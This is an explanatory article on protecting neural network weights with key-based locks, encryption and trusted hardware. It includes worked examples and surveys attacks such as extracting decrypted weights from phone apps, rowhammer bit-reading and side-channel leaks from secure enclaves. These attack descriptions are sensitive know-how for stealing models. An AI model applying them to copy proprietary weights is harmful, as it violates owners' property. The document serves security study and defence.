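# Locking neural network weights with a secret key

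## What does it mean to lock a neural network with a key?

Locking a neural network means altering a trained model so that it predicts correctly only for someone who holds a secret key. The owner distributes this locked model and gives the key to paying users or builds it into the devices they buy. Anyone else who gets the file can still run it, but its answers are little better than guesses. Early schemes mostly protected image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. More recent ones also protect language models that run on customers' hardware.

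### What a weight file contains

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a list or grid of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each step, called a layer, multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants (the weights, or parameters), adds up the products and passes the sums on. A training program sets the weights by comparing the network's predictions with the right answers on many examples and repeatedly making small changes that reduce the error.

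Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, write a typical layer as z = g(Wu + b). Here u is the layer's input, W is a matrix (grid) of weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and g is a fixed function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

Neural networks for images rely on convolutional layers. A colour picture enters the network as three grids of equal size, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolution kernel is a small grid of weights, often three by three, that slides over a channel. At each position, a three-by-three kernel multiplies the nine values beneath it by its nine weights and adds the products. A layer has one kernel for each pair of input and output channels, so a layer that turns 3 channels into 64 has 192 kernels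 and, with nine weights in each, 1,728 kernel weights. Deeper layers, with hundreds of input and output channels, have tens of thousands of kernels.

BatchNorm layers often sit between the convolutions. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced them to speed up training. For each channel, BatchNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale, gamma, and adds a learned shift, beta:

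y = gamma × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + beta

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If a channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, standardising turns the value 14 into 2. With gamma 3 and beta 1, the layer then outputs 7. After training, the mean and variance stay fixed, so the layer reduces to one multiplication and one addition per value.

The weights hold everything the network has learned. The architecture, or arrangement of layers, is seldom secret. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that most industrial systems use well-published designs. Standard software can run any of these designs, so a thief who copies the weight file has a working model without needing the training data or paying for the computing. The thief doesn't have to break in, either. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe in *IDEA* a customer who legally buys a model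 once and then sells its predictions over the internet.

### Watermarks and locks

The first answer to this problem was watermarking, which hides a mark in a model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models*, credit Uchida and colleagues with the earliest scheme, which adds a term to the training objective so that the weights of a middle layer encode a message. Many later watermarks train the network to give odd, prearranged answers to a secret set of images, so the owner can test a suspect online service just by sending it those images.

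Either kind helps only after the theft, and only if the owner finds the copy. Until then, the stolen model works at full quality. A lock is meant to make the copy useless from the start. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calls the two approaches reactive and proactive. Its proactive methods include ones that alter convolution kernels, BatchNorm layers, neurons or individual weights. An owner can use a watermark and a lock together, but locks have had far less attention. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image and video generators, lists three locking methods and twelve model watermarks.

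"Locking" can also refer to related but different methods. Some schemes put the key in the input. Xu and colleagues, for example, hide it invisibly in each picture, and their network classifies only pictures that carry it. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a lock that has no key. The model runs normally for everyone, but it takes a lot of resources to fine-tune, that is, to train further for a new purpose.

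### A lock on four numbers

The smallest useful example has two inputs, two classes and four weights. Its weight matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first row produces the score for class 1, the second row produces the score for class 2, and each column corresponds to one input. The owner locks the model by swapping the two columns, which changes the rows to (0, 1) and (2, 0). For the input (3, 1), the scores are computed as follows.

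| Weights | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1×3 + 0×1 = 3 | 0×3 + 2×1 = 2 | class 1 |
| Locked (columns swapped) | 0×3 + 1×1 = 1 | 2×3 + 0×1 = 6 | class 2 |
| Unlocked (swapped back) | 1×3 + 0×1 = 3 | 0×3 + 2×1 = 2 | class 1 |

The swap keeps every value in the matrix but pairs each input with the other input's weights, which is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The key is the instruction "exchange columns 1 and 2", and anyone who follows it recovers the original matrix exactly.

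The key holder can also leave the weights locked and use the key to swap the inputs instead. With the inputs swapped to (1, 3), the locked matrix gives the correct scores, 0×1 + 1×3 = 3 and 2×1 + 0×3 = 2. *MirageNet* (2026) contains the same identity for convolutions, where reordering the input channels and the kernels in the same way leaves the sum over channels unchanged. The device can then run the model without restoring the weights.

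On the input (1, 1), the locked matrix still gives the same scores as the original, (1, 2). A locked model's accuracy should fall to chance rather than zero, because a thief could use a two-class model that was always wrong by reversing its answers. Chance accuracy is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. Wang and colleagues report 1.02% accuracy for their locked model on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in a hundred classes.

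### Why the right key costs little or no accuracy

If unlocking restores exactly the same weights, the model makes the same predictions, so no experiment is needed to show that its accuracy is unchanged. This is true of any lock that only rearranges the weights, and also of the lock that Wang and colleagues define, in which the key is a list of positions and values. Locking sets the weights at those positions to zero, and unlocking writes the original values back.

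Jiang and colleagues describe the methods that alter a finished model as "almost reversible". Locks that add numbers to the weights and later subtract them are not perfectly reversible because a computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) use such a lock in *AdvParams*, adding small numbers to a few chosen weights and recording where and how much in the key. To see how rounding changes a weight, suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 456 to the weight 1.23 gives 457.23, which it stores as 457, and subtracting 456 then leaves 1.00 instead of 1.23. The error is worst when the added number is much larger than the weight, and it also depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports larger rounding errors in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 than in 32-bit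 FP32.

Rounding also affects reordering if the weights stay locked while the model runs, because the device then adds the same products in a different order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that floating-point addition rounds each time, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). The difference is usually in the last digits of a score and will rarely change which class scores highest.

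Other locks are built in during training. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) train the network as a function of the key from the beginning, with key bits that decide whether chosen neurons flip their values. There is therefore no unlocked original to go back to. Because the key constrains training, the network's accuracy may match an ordinary network's or fall a little short. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) notes a slight drop for an earlier scheme that trained a classifier together with a secret perturbation of its inputs. Adding such a lock to an already trained model also requires training it again.

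### What a good lock has to do

Xu and colleagues state three requirements as inequalities. They wrote them for keys hidden in pictures, but they also apply to locked weights. In these inequalities, A is the original model's accuracy, ε₁ is a small tolerance, and ε₂ is a large gap.

- With the correct key, accuracy must differ from A by less than ε₁ (fidelity).
- With no key, accuracy must fall below A by more than ε₂ (effectiveness).
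- With a wrong key, including a key issued to another customer, it must also fall by more than ε₂ (uniqueness).

The third condition matters once an owner sells separately locked copies. If one customer's key opened every copy, a single leak would defeat the whole scheme, and nobody could trace it. Separate keys create another problem, because two customers with differently altered copies can compare the files to find which weights differ. Jiang and colleagues list such collusion as the weakness of AdvParams.

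A fourth requirement is that the lock should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Auguste Kerckhoffs stated this principle for cryptography in 1883, and *Sitatapatra* (2019) applies it to neural networks with built-in keys. Designs are hard to keep secret because researchers publish their methods and thieves can take software apart, and an owner can replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked design.

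The two-column lock fails this standard because it has only two possible keys. Ten columns have 3,628,800 possible orders and a real layer has vastly more, which prevents an attacker from trying them all but not from working out the order some other way. An ordinary cipher turns a file into what looks like noise, whereas a locked weight file still contains weights, most or all of them genuine. Wang and colleagues say that their "key" controls usage and is not a cryptographic key.

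### Four attackers

How secure a lock is depends on what the attacker has besides the locked file. The research often considers four kinds of attacker, each better equipped than the last. All four can read every weight in the file and, by Kerckhoffs's principle, are assumed to know how the lock works.

The weakest attacker has only the file. Against the two-column lock, this attacker can try both orders and get the scores (3, 2) and (1, 6), but can't tell which is right. An attacker can learn more from a real file. A weight far outside the usual range for its layer stands out, which is why AdvParams keeps its altered weights within that range. Weights set to exactly zero also stand out, so a lock of the kind Wang and colleagues define has to rely more on the secrecy of the missing values than on the secrecy of their positions.

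The next attacker also has some data. One labelled example, the input (3, 1) marked "class 1", reveals the order of the two columns. An attacker facing a real network can test candidate keys on a few hundred examples, or ignore the key and train the locked model further until it works again. Wang and colleagues allow their attacker a limited amount of suitable data and any further training of this kind.

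An attacker with an oracle also has a working copy of the network, such as a legally bought device, that returns outputs but does not reveal its weights. This attacker can choose any input and learn the correct output, so a shortage of labelled examples no longer matters much. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a lock for language models and other generative models that is designed to resist such an attacker, who can query an activated chip or a cloud service and has a small part of the training data.

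The strongest of the four attackers also has the public checkpoint. Many commercial models start as a freely downloadable model, which a company fine-tunes on private data, and the fine-tuned weights stay close to the public ones. Suppose the public version of the toy matrix has columns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.8). The first column of the locked matrix, (0, 2), closely matches the second public column, so the attacker can find the swap without running the model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this attacker on devices where the locked weights pass through an unprotected chip. In that study, the attacker also collects labelled examples by querying the device, typically fewer than 1% of the number in the original training set. The attack counts as a success if the rebuilt model comes within five percentage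 points of the original's accuracy, so the attacker doesn't need to recover every weight.

None of the four breaks into the hardware that stores the key. Wang, Li, Zhou and their colleagues all exclude that attack. This is reasonable for comparing locks, but an owner choosing a lock would have to consider it.

### Disruption is not secrecy

Papers on locking most often report wrong-key accuracy. In AdvParams, Xue and colleagues changed only 47 of a network's 850,864 weights, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, fell from 92.02% to 10.86%. But this measures only how well the network works for a thief who runs the file as it stands. Anyone who has the file can still read the other 850,817 weights, which are unaltered.

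Xue and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the published procedure, repeats its search for the most influential weights and subtracts the change that the formula predicts. Accuracy rose to 62.03% on CIFAR-10 and reached 56.28% and 63.92% on two other image sets. The paper counts these results as robustness because they remain well below the original accuracy. They seem less favorable under Kerckhoffs's principle, since an attacker who knew the method but not the key recovered more than half of the accuracy that the lock had removed.

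Zhou and colleagues find that locking a weight matrix by reordering or rescaling its columns can also ruin the predictions completely without keeping the weights secret. Even after both operations, each column still points along the same line as before, so an attacker with the public checkpoint can use that direction to put the column back in its place.

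## Why not just encrypt the weight file with an ordinary cipher?

An encrypted file has none of the unaltered weights, outlying values or telltale column directions that an attacker can use in a locked file. Free, well-tested software can encrypt a model in seconds, so it isn't obvious why anyone would choose a weaker method.

### What file encryption secures

The usual cipher is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes under a secret key of 16, 24 or 32 bytes. In AES-GCM, a common way of using it, the computer encrypts a running counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits. It then combines the stream with the file by XOR, which flips each data bit where the stream has a 1. If one byte of a weight is 01101001 and the stream is 11000101, the encrypted byte is 10101100, and applying the same stream again restores the original. AES-GCM also attaches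 a short tag computed from the key and the encrypted data. With a wrong key the tag doesn't match, so the software reports an error instead of loading the model, whereas a locked model still runs without its key but performs badly.

MindSpore, a programming framework for neural networks, can encrypt weight files with an ordinary cipher. Its documentation page *Model Encryption Protection* shows how a developer passes a 16-byte key and the name "AES-GCM" to the function that saves the weights, then passes the same key to the function that loads them. The same option also encrypts files that contain both the architecture and the weights.

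An ordinary cipher such as AES protects the model in storage and in transit over a network. It is far stronger than a weight lock against a thief who copies the file from a server or intercepts a download. Sample data and a public checkpoint help an attacker repair or unscramble a locked model, but not decrypt an AES file.

The documentation also shows the limits of this protection. It warns developers to overwrite the key in memory after use, because anyone who finds the key there can decrypt the file. The tool that prepares models for phones and other small devices takes the encrypted file and the key and outputs an unencrypted model.

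### The weights in memory

A processor can't do ordinary arithmetic with encrypted weights, so the software decrypts them into memory, where they usually stay while the model is in use. On a phone or laptop, the device's owner can inspect that memory and may be the person trying to steal the weights.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues measured how often this exposed models in phone apps. They collected 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) had no encryption. For the rest, they built a tool that watches an app's memory while it runs. By default, the tool copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them. By then the app had decrypted and loaded the whole model, and most apps had not erased it.

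The researchers analysed 82 apps but could get only 29 to run their models, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper reports 66%). Other apps used the same models with the same protection, which brought the number affected to 347. One loan app had encrypted its models several times over, and the tool still captured them. Sun and colleagues attribute the 11 failures to the limits of a deliberately simple tool, so a skilled attacker could probably have extracted models from more of the 29 apps.

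Later results are more mixed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a large study in which researchers extracted 48.81% of models from the app packages. In the same study, methods that read memory or exploited indirect signals worked on a test bench but often failed on real apps. The review also covers DeMistify, a tool that writes scripts to run the model inside someone else's app and bypass its licence check. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. A thief who works this way needs neither the key nor a copy of the weights, because the app decrypts them.

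Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of AI security on phones, that protection must cover every form a model takes on the device, including the decrypted copy in memory. They consider existing defences only partial.

The thief doesn't even have to control the machine. Operating systems keep programs from reading each other's memory, but *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) got around this with a hardware fault called rowhammer. If a program accesses one row of memory cells rapidly enough, a vulnerable bit in the next row can flip, depending on the bits directly above and below it. The thief therefore arranges for a row of weights to lie next to a row of their own data, repeatedly accesses the memory, and checks whether their own bit has flipped, which reveals one bit of a weight.

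To get the weights into position, the attacking program fills most of the memory, which forces the operating system to move the victim's data out to disk. It then releases selected pieces of memory in a particular order, so the weights load into those pieces the next time the model runs.

The researchers attacked ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with its 11 million weights stored as 8-bit numbers. In 10.4 days they recovered about 90% of the weights' leading bits, which show whether each weight is positive or negative. They then used these signs and about 8% of the original training images to train a copy. The copy reached 88.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.16% for the original. A copy trained on the same number of images with knowledge of only the architecture reached 72.68%. The test computer had an older type of memory (DDR3), and the attack has to run on the victim's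 machine for a long time. But encrypting the file would not have prevented the attack, because it reads the weights after they are decrypted.

### Is a full cipher too slow?

Designers of locks sometimes argue that a full cipher would slow the model down too much. In *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021) make this argument about decrypting weights during use and propose swapping parts of the weights instead. Whether the argument holds depends on how often the device has to decrypt.

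A language model with 7 billion two-byte (16-bit) weights has a 14 GB file. Goldstein and colleagues cite an AES-GCM circuit that handles about 150 gigabits, or 18.75 GB, a second. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs language models on phone-type chips. Using software decryption, its test board decrypted 8,137 MB in 891.9 milliseconds, or about 9.1 GB a second.

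A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a conventional design uses nearly all of its weights for each token. At the two speeds above, decryption alone would take the following times.

| When the device decrypts | AES-GCM circuit (18.75 GB/s) | Software on the test board (9.1 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at loading | 0.75 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| For every token of a 100-token answer | 75 seconds | 153 seconds |

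Decrypting the file once adds little delay. The test board read its model from storage at about 2 GB a second, so reading 14 GB would take 7 seconds. A device can decrypt one part of the file while it reads the next, so the user might not notice the difference.

Decrypting the weights again for every token is far too slow in software. With a dedicated circuit, the added delay depends on the memory's speed. Goldstein and colleagues give the speed of ordinary phone and computer memory at the time as just over 80 gigabits, or 10 gigabytes, a second. At 10 GB a second, fetching the weights takes 1.4 seconds per token even without encryption, and the circuit needs only 0.75 seconds to decrypt them. The circuit could decrypt the weights as they arrive, adding very little delay.

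With faster memory that delivered 1,000 GB a second, the chip would need more than 50 of these circuits working in parallel. AES-GCM allows this, since a device can decrypt different blocks at the same time, but the circuits take up space on the chip. Goldstein and colleagues consider even one circuit too large for small devices and suggest PRINCE, a simpler cipher whose circuit is 14 to 16 times smaller.

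The speed argument is therefore wrong about decryption at loading and only partly right about decryption during use. A better argument for locks is that the device's owner controls the processor. If ordinary software decrypts one layer at a time and erases it afterwards, less of the model is exposed at any moment, but the owner can still copy each layer as it appears.

### Deep-Lock: a small piece of AES for every weight

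Alam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, tried to get some of the strength of a cipher at a lower cost. Their scheme borrows two parts of AES. One is the S-box, a fixed table that replaces each of the 256 possible byte values with a different one. The other is the key schedule, a procedure that expands a short master key into many derived keys. Deep-Lock gives each weight a derived key k of its own, and locks and unlocks the weight as follows, where S is the table and S⁻¹ is the same table read in reverse:

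locked weight = S(weight XOR k)

weight = S⁻¹(locked weight) XOR k

Suppose one byte of a weight is 58 and its key byte is 105. The XOR of the two is 83, which the AES table replaces with 237, the value stored in the locked file. To unlock it, the device looks up 237 in the reverse table, gets 83, and XORs that with 105 to recover 58. With a wrong key byte, the last step gives a different number. Because a weight's bytes together encode its sign, size and digits, one wrong byte can turn a small weight into an enormous one.

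The user supplies the master key with every query, and the software derives the keys from it and decrypts the weights again. Alam and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software licensing, where a program checks a product key once and then leaves the unlocked model in memory. In a device, they would store the master key in a security chip that they assume the attacker can't read.

The scheme was tested on three small image classifiers: one for handwritten digits (MNIST) with 86,166 weights, one for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) with 180,438, and one for CIFAR-10 with 1,250,858. All three kept their original accuracy with the correct key. With 100 random wrong keys, they did no better than guessing on average, and retraining on a tenth of the training data didn't restore their accuracy.

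Decryption takes longer when a network has more weights. Predictions were only slightly slower for the two smaller networks, but the slowdown was more noticeable for the CIFAR-10 network, which has over 14 times as many weights as the one for digits. These times are for software that decrypts the weights one after another, and Alam and colleagues expect dedicated hardware to be much faster. But their largest network is thousands of times smaller than a language model with 7 billion weights.

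Deep-Lock is also much weaker than AES. The full cipher substitutes bytes in ten or more rounds and mixes them together between rounds, so that even someone who knows part of the original data can't work out the key. Deep-Lock substitutes once. An attacker who knows a single original weight can reverse the locking step and compute its key:

k = S⁻¹(locked weight) XOR weight

A public checkpoint could supply such weights, because companies sometimes leave whole layers unchanged when they fine-tune a model. An attacker might then be able to work out the keys for the other weights too. The standard AES schedule turns a 128-bit master key into only 176 bytes, far too few for a million weights, and Alam and colleagues don't explain how they produced the rest. If they continued the schedule by the same rule or repeated it, an attacker could calculate all the other bytes from any 16 consecutive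 ones, so the keys of four neighbouring 32-bit weights would unlock the whole network. The paper's tests don't cover this case, because the attacker in them has the locked weights and some labelled data but no original weights.

Decrypting at every query doesn't keep the weights from a paying customer, either. The customer's device holds the key, and its software must decrypt each weight before multiplying by it. An attacker can intercept the decryption routine, which is how Sun and colleagues captured the model in one of the phone apps they studied.

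### Running the whole model in protected hardware

All these attacks require access to the memory that holds the decrypted weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory the device's owner and operating system can't read. If the whole model runs inside a TEE, ordinary encryption is enough for the file, because the decrypted weights never appear outside the TEE.

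*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the key gets to the device. The device's trusted execution environment (TEE) sends the model owner's server a signed report showing that it is genuine and runs the expected software. After checking the report, the server agrees on a key with the TEE over a secure connection. The device then downloads the encrypted model, and the TEE decrypts it internally.

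Until recently, running a whole model in a TEE was very slow, because the TEEs in phones and laptops had little memory and couldn't use the graphics processor (GPU) or other chips that speed up neural networks. Mao and colleagues' system does most of the work on an ordinary GPU, which receives only disguised weights. It takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, and they found it 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE. By these figures, running everything in the TEE takes more than 20 times as long as running an unprotected model.

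TZ-LLM reduces this overhead considerably. It uses TrustZone, the TEE in many Arm chips, which divides the chip into an ordinary side and a secure side. Wang, Shi and colleagues first measured the delays without any special design, using a version of Llama-3 with 8 billion 8-bit weights. Starting the model on the secure side took an extra 11.6 seconds, of which decryption took only 0.9 seconds. Most of the rest was spent finding memory, reading the file and starting the software. The CPU then took another 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

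TZ-LLM saves time by computing with a language model's first layers while it loads and decrypts the later ones, which is possible because the model uses its layers in a fixed order. It also speeds up the computation by giving the secure side access to the neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit designed for this kind of arithmetic. The full control software for the NPU has around 60,000 lines of code, too much to trust with secrets. TZ-LLM leaves most of it on the ordinary side and puts about 1,000 lines on the secure side, where they check each job before starting it.

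In tests with four models, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear than on an unprotected system that also loaded its weights from storage. After that, the models produced tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly, mainly because of switching between the two sides. Compared with an unprotected system that already had the model in memory, the wait for the first token was up to 8.5 times as long, although with 512-token prompts it was only 13.0% to 18.9% longer. Keeping some decrypted weights in secure memory between questions shortens the wait but leaves less memory for other apps.

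The model's owner still has to trust the chip, the NPU, the secure side's small operating system, and the program that runs the model. An error in any of these could expose the weights. Wang, Shi and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the memory chips, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory.

*ASGARD* (2025) reports an even smaller slowdown, near zero, with a different design. It isolates the model by virtualization, in which a layer of software beneath the operating system controls which memory and devices each program can use. The whole model runs in the protected area with direct access to the NPU. The design works on an existing Arm chip without changes to the manufacturers' software, but the model's owner has to trust the virtualization layer as well as the chip.

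For larger models, some of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have TEEs of their own. The main processor and the GPU encrypt what they send each other, so if the model stays in the GPU's memory, most of this extra work happens once, when the model loads. A company could use such a GPU to run its model on a customer's server or in a cloud it doesn't fully trust. It would have to trust the makers of both chips, though, and Mao and colleagues point out that this hardware isn't available in phones and laptops.

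A weight lock adds little on a device that can run the whole model in a TEE at these speeds. The case for locks is strongest on devices that have no TEE, or whose TEE can't use the fast chip.

### What still leaks from a TEE

A TEE hides the contents of memory, but an attacker can still observe other effects of the computation, known as side channels. In TZ-LLM, for example, an attacker on the ordinary side can see the size of each block of weights and how long each NPU job takes. *DNN Latency Sequencing* attacks Intel's SGX, a TEE for computers, by pausing the protected program after single instructions and measuring the delays. The delays reveal the type and number of layers but not the weights. This is usually a minor loss, since most companies use published architectures.

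*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious leak in AMD's SEV, a TEE for servers. SEV encrypts everything it writes to memory, but it does so deterministically, so the same value written to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Whoever runs the server can't read the values but can see whether two successive writes to an address were equal, as happens when a program adds zero to a running total and stores it again. The pattern of repeats depends on the numbers in the calculation, and therefore on the weights.

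The pattern is too incomplete to reveal each weight, so the researchers recorded patterns from many networks of their own and trained another network to turn a pattern into weights that do the same job as the originals. The attacker needs to know only the general type of input and task, and doesn't have to query the victim's model.

On two-class tasks, the generated networks were 77% to 97% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, and most of the original classifiers scored between 90% and 98%. On one ten-class task, a single generated network reached 68% to 73%, and a vote among 21 of them reached 91% to 94%.

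These results show that the leak is real, but they don't show that an attacker could steal a commercial language model. Most of the tasks had only two classes. For the networks that ran entirely inside the TEE, the researchers simulated the recordings, because the available tool didn't work with AMD's latest firmware. The largest networks they attacked had only some of their layers in the TEE.

Arm's newer CCA, Intel's TDX and recent versions of SGX also use deterministic encryption. Yuan and colleagues say an attacker could get the same information from them with physical equipment, such as a probe on the connection between processor and memory. *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, by Peng, Li and Zhang, traces other attacks, including some that replace or replay encrypted data, to flaws in how TEEs encrypt memory. TrustZone avoids the leak from deterministic encryption only because it doesn't encrypt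 memory at all, so a probe on a phone running TZ-LLM could pick up the unencrypted weights.

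## How does scrambling convolution kernels lock a network, and can the order be recovered?

Some locks only rearrange weights, which even a device with no usable TEE can do quickly. They extend the two-column swap to layers with thousands of kernels. The number of possible orders is enormous, but many of them give the same network, and the published schemes use only a tiny fraction of the rest.

### Reorderings that change nothing

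Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden values and one output. The first layer's matrix has rows (1, 1) and (2, 0), and each row produces one hidden value. For the input (1, 2), the hidden values are 3 and 2. ReLU doesn't change them because both are positive. The second layer has weights (1, 4), so the output is 1×3 + 4×2 = 11.

Swapping the two rows of the first layer changes the hidden values to 2 and 3, and the output becomes 1×2 + 4×3 = 14 instead of the correct 11. But if the second layer's weights are also swapped, to (4, 1), the output is 4×2 + 1×3 = 11 again, and the two swaps cancel out in the same way for every other input.

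Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey changes of this kind, which alter the weights but not what the network computes. If W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' matrices, g is a function such as ReLU and P is any reordering of the hidden values, then

W₂P⁻¹ g(PW₁x) = W₂ g(W₁x)

The rule works because g acts on each value separately, so reordering the values before applying g gives the same result as reordering them after. A layer with n hidden values has n! (n factorial) equivalent orders, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that the counts for separate layers multiply. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes a similar symmetry for the channels of convolutional networks. To move a channel, the owner moves all the kernels that produce it, its BatchNorm numbers, and the kernels in the next layer that take it as input. A layer with 64 channels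 has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orders.

Reordering a layer's channels therefore locks a network only where the next layer isn't reordered to match. An attacker can get a working model by restoring the original order or by reordering the next layer to fit the shuffled channels.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) shows that an attacker can copy a language model without knowing the original order of its weights. The target system hides the weights by shuffling the values that pass between layers. The attack recovers each weight matrix with its rows and columns in an unknown order, but the orders of neighbouring matrices match, so together they work as a copy of the model. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) describes an attack on convolutional layers that works whether the system keeps one order or picks a new one for each query. It needs 5,712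 queries for a classifier with 21 such layers. Both attackers see correct intermediate values in shuffled order, but a thief with only a locked file does not.

A lock can avoid the symmetry by moving pieces smaller than a whole output channel. If kernels move individually, those that produced one output channel end up spread over several, and reordering the next layer cannot regroup them. Moving the weights inside a kernel has a similar effect. *Interfaces and Modules* explains that the result is a different convolution, not a relabeled version of the original.

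### Arnold's cat map

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Chaotic Weights*, move individual kernels. Each kernel has a position (x, y), where x is the input channel it reads and y is the output channel it contributes to. Within a square of S by S kernels, the lock moves the kernel at (x, y) to

x′ = x + y (mod S)

y′ = x + 2y (mod S)

where "mod S" means the remainder after division by S. This is Arnold's cat map, which the mathematician Vladimir Arnold illustrated in the 1960s with a picture of a cat. The owner applies it τ (tau) times, which amounts to multiplying each position by the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 2]] raised to the power τ. The entries of that power are Fibonacci numbers, so a computer can calculate the final positions directly. In a fully connected layer, single weights take the place of kernels.

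With S = 4 and channels numbered from 0, the kernel at (0, 2) moves to (2, 4), which becomes (2, 0) because 4 divided by 4 leaves no remainder. The kernel that connected input channel 0 to output channel 2 now connects input channel 2 to output channel 0. The table shows the whole square after one application, with each kernel labeled by its original position.

| | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
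|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Input 1 | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Input 2 | (0, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Input 3 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |

To undo one application, the device computes x = 2x′ − y′ and y = y′ − x′, again taking remainders. For (2, 0) this gives (4, −2), which is (0, 2) modulo 4. (The inverse formula printed in the paper has two of its coefficients the wrong way round.)

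Applying the map enough times also restores the original order. With S = 4, for example, the kernel at (0, 2) goes to (2, 0), then to (2, 2), then back to (0, 2). Three applications return every kernel to its place, so τ = 1 and τ = 2 give the only distinct scrambled orders, and higher values repeat the same cycle.

The key lists the locked layers, with S and τ for each. A more general version of the matrix includes two more integers, p and q, but Lin and colleagues set both to 1 for speed and leave them out of the key.

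The device restores each layer just before using it and scrambles it again afterwards. Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the restored weights inside the chip, where the owner cannot access them.

### Accuracy and speed

Lin and colleagues tested the lock on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. One of their classifiers was VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers and an accuracy of about 70.5%. They scrambled one layer at a time, using the largest square that would fit.

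Scrambling the first layer hardly affected accuracy, which was still 69.29%. That layer has only three input channels, so the square covers just 9 of its 192 kernels, and the kernel at (0, 0) never moves. Scrambling any one of nine other layers reduced accuracy to 1% or less. The remaining three layers have twice as many output channels as input channels, so the square covers only half of their kernels. Scrambling any one of these left accuracy above 1% but below 50.59%.

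The size of the scrambled square also made a large difference in ResNet-18, whose normal accuracy is 69.76%. Scrambling all 512 by 512 kernels of one layer in its last block reduced accuracy to 0.196%. Scrambling a 256 by 256 square in the same layer, a quarter of the kernels, reduced it only to 61.49%.

In GoogLeNet, another standard classifier, locking more layers made up for the weaker effect of each one.

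| Locked layers in GoogLeNet | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|
| None | 69.78% |
| One | 38.27% |
| Two | 4.76% |
| Three | 0.58% |

The slowdown also depends on the scrambled square. An unlocked VGG-16 classified 211.86 images a second. With the fastest key tested, which scrambled a 48 by 48 square in an early layer, the locked network classified 208.33 images a second, and with the slowest, 104.17. The keys therefore added between 0.08 and 4.9 milliseconds per image.

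Lin and colleagues' procedure for choosing a key favours such small squares because it selects the key that is quickest to undo among those that cut accuracy by a chosen amount, which they set at 20 percentage points. A ResNet-18 that lost only 20 points would still classify almost half of the photographs correctly, which might be good enough for some thieves.

### How many keys are there?

Lin and colleagues estimate that trying every key for VGG-16 would take about 21 million years at one try a second. They get the total of 6.8 × 10¹⁴ tries by multiplying 2¹³ possible sets of locked layers by 305² × 305², where 305 is the average number of channels, and by ten values of τ.

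That number of tries is about 2⁴⁹, so the lock would have a 49-bit key, compared with at least 128 bits for AES. A million computers working together would need only about 21 years.

The estimate also doesn't fit the key that the paper defines. The following counts are a separate calculation based on the map's formula, not results that Lin and colleagues published.

Few values of τ are useful, because the map repeats. With S = 512, every kernel is back in place after 384 applications, so only 383 values scramble anything, which is less than 9 bits of key. With S = 48, the size in the fastest VGG-16 key, the map repeats after 12 applications, so only 11 values are useful. The cycle is never longer than 3S.

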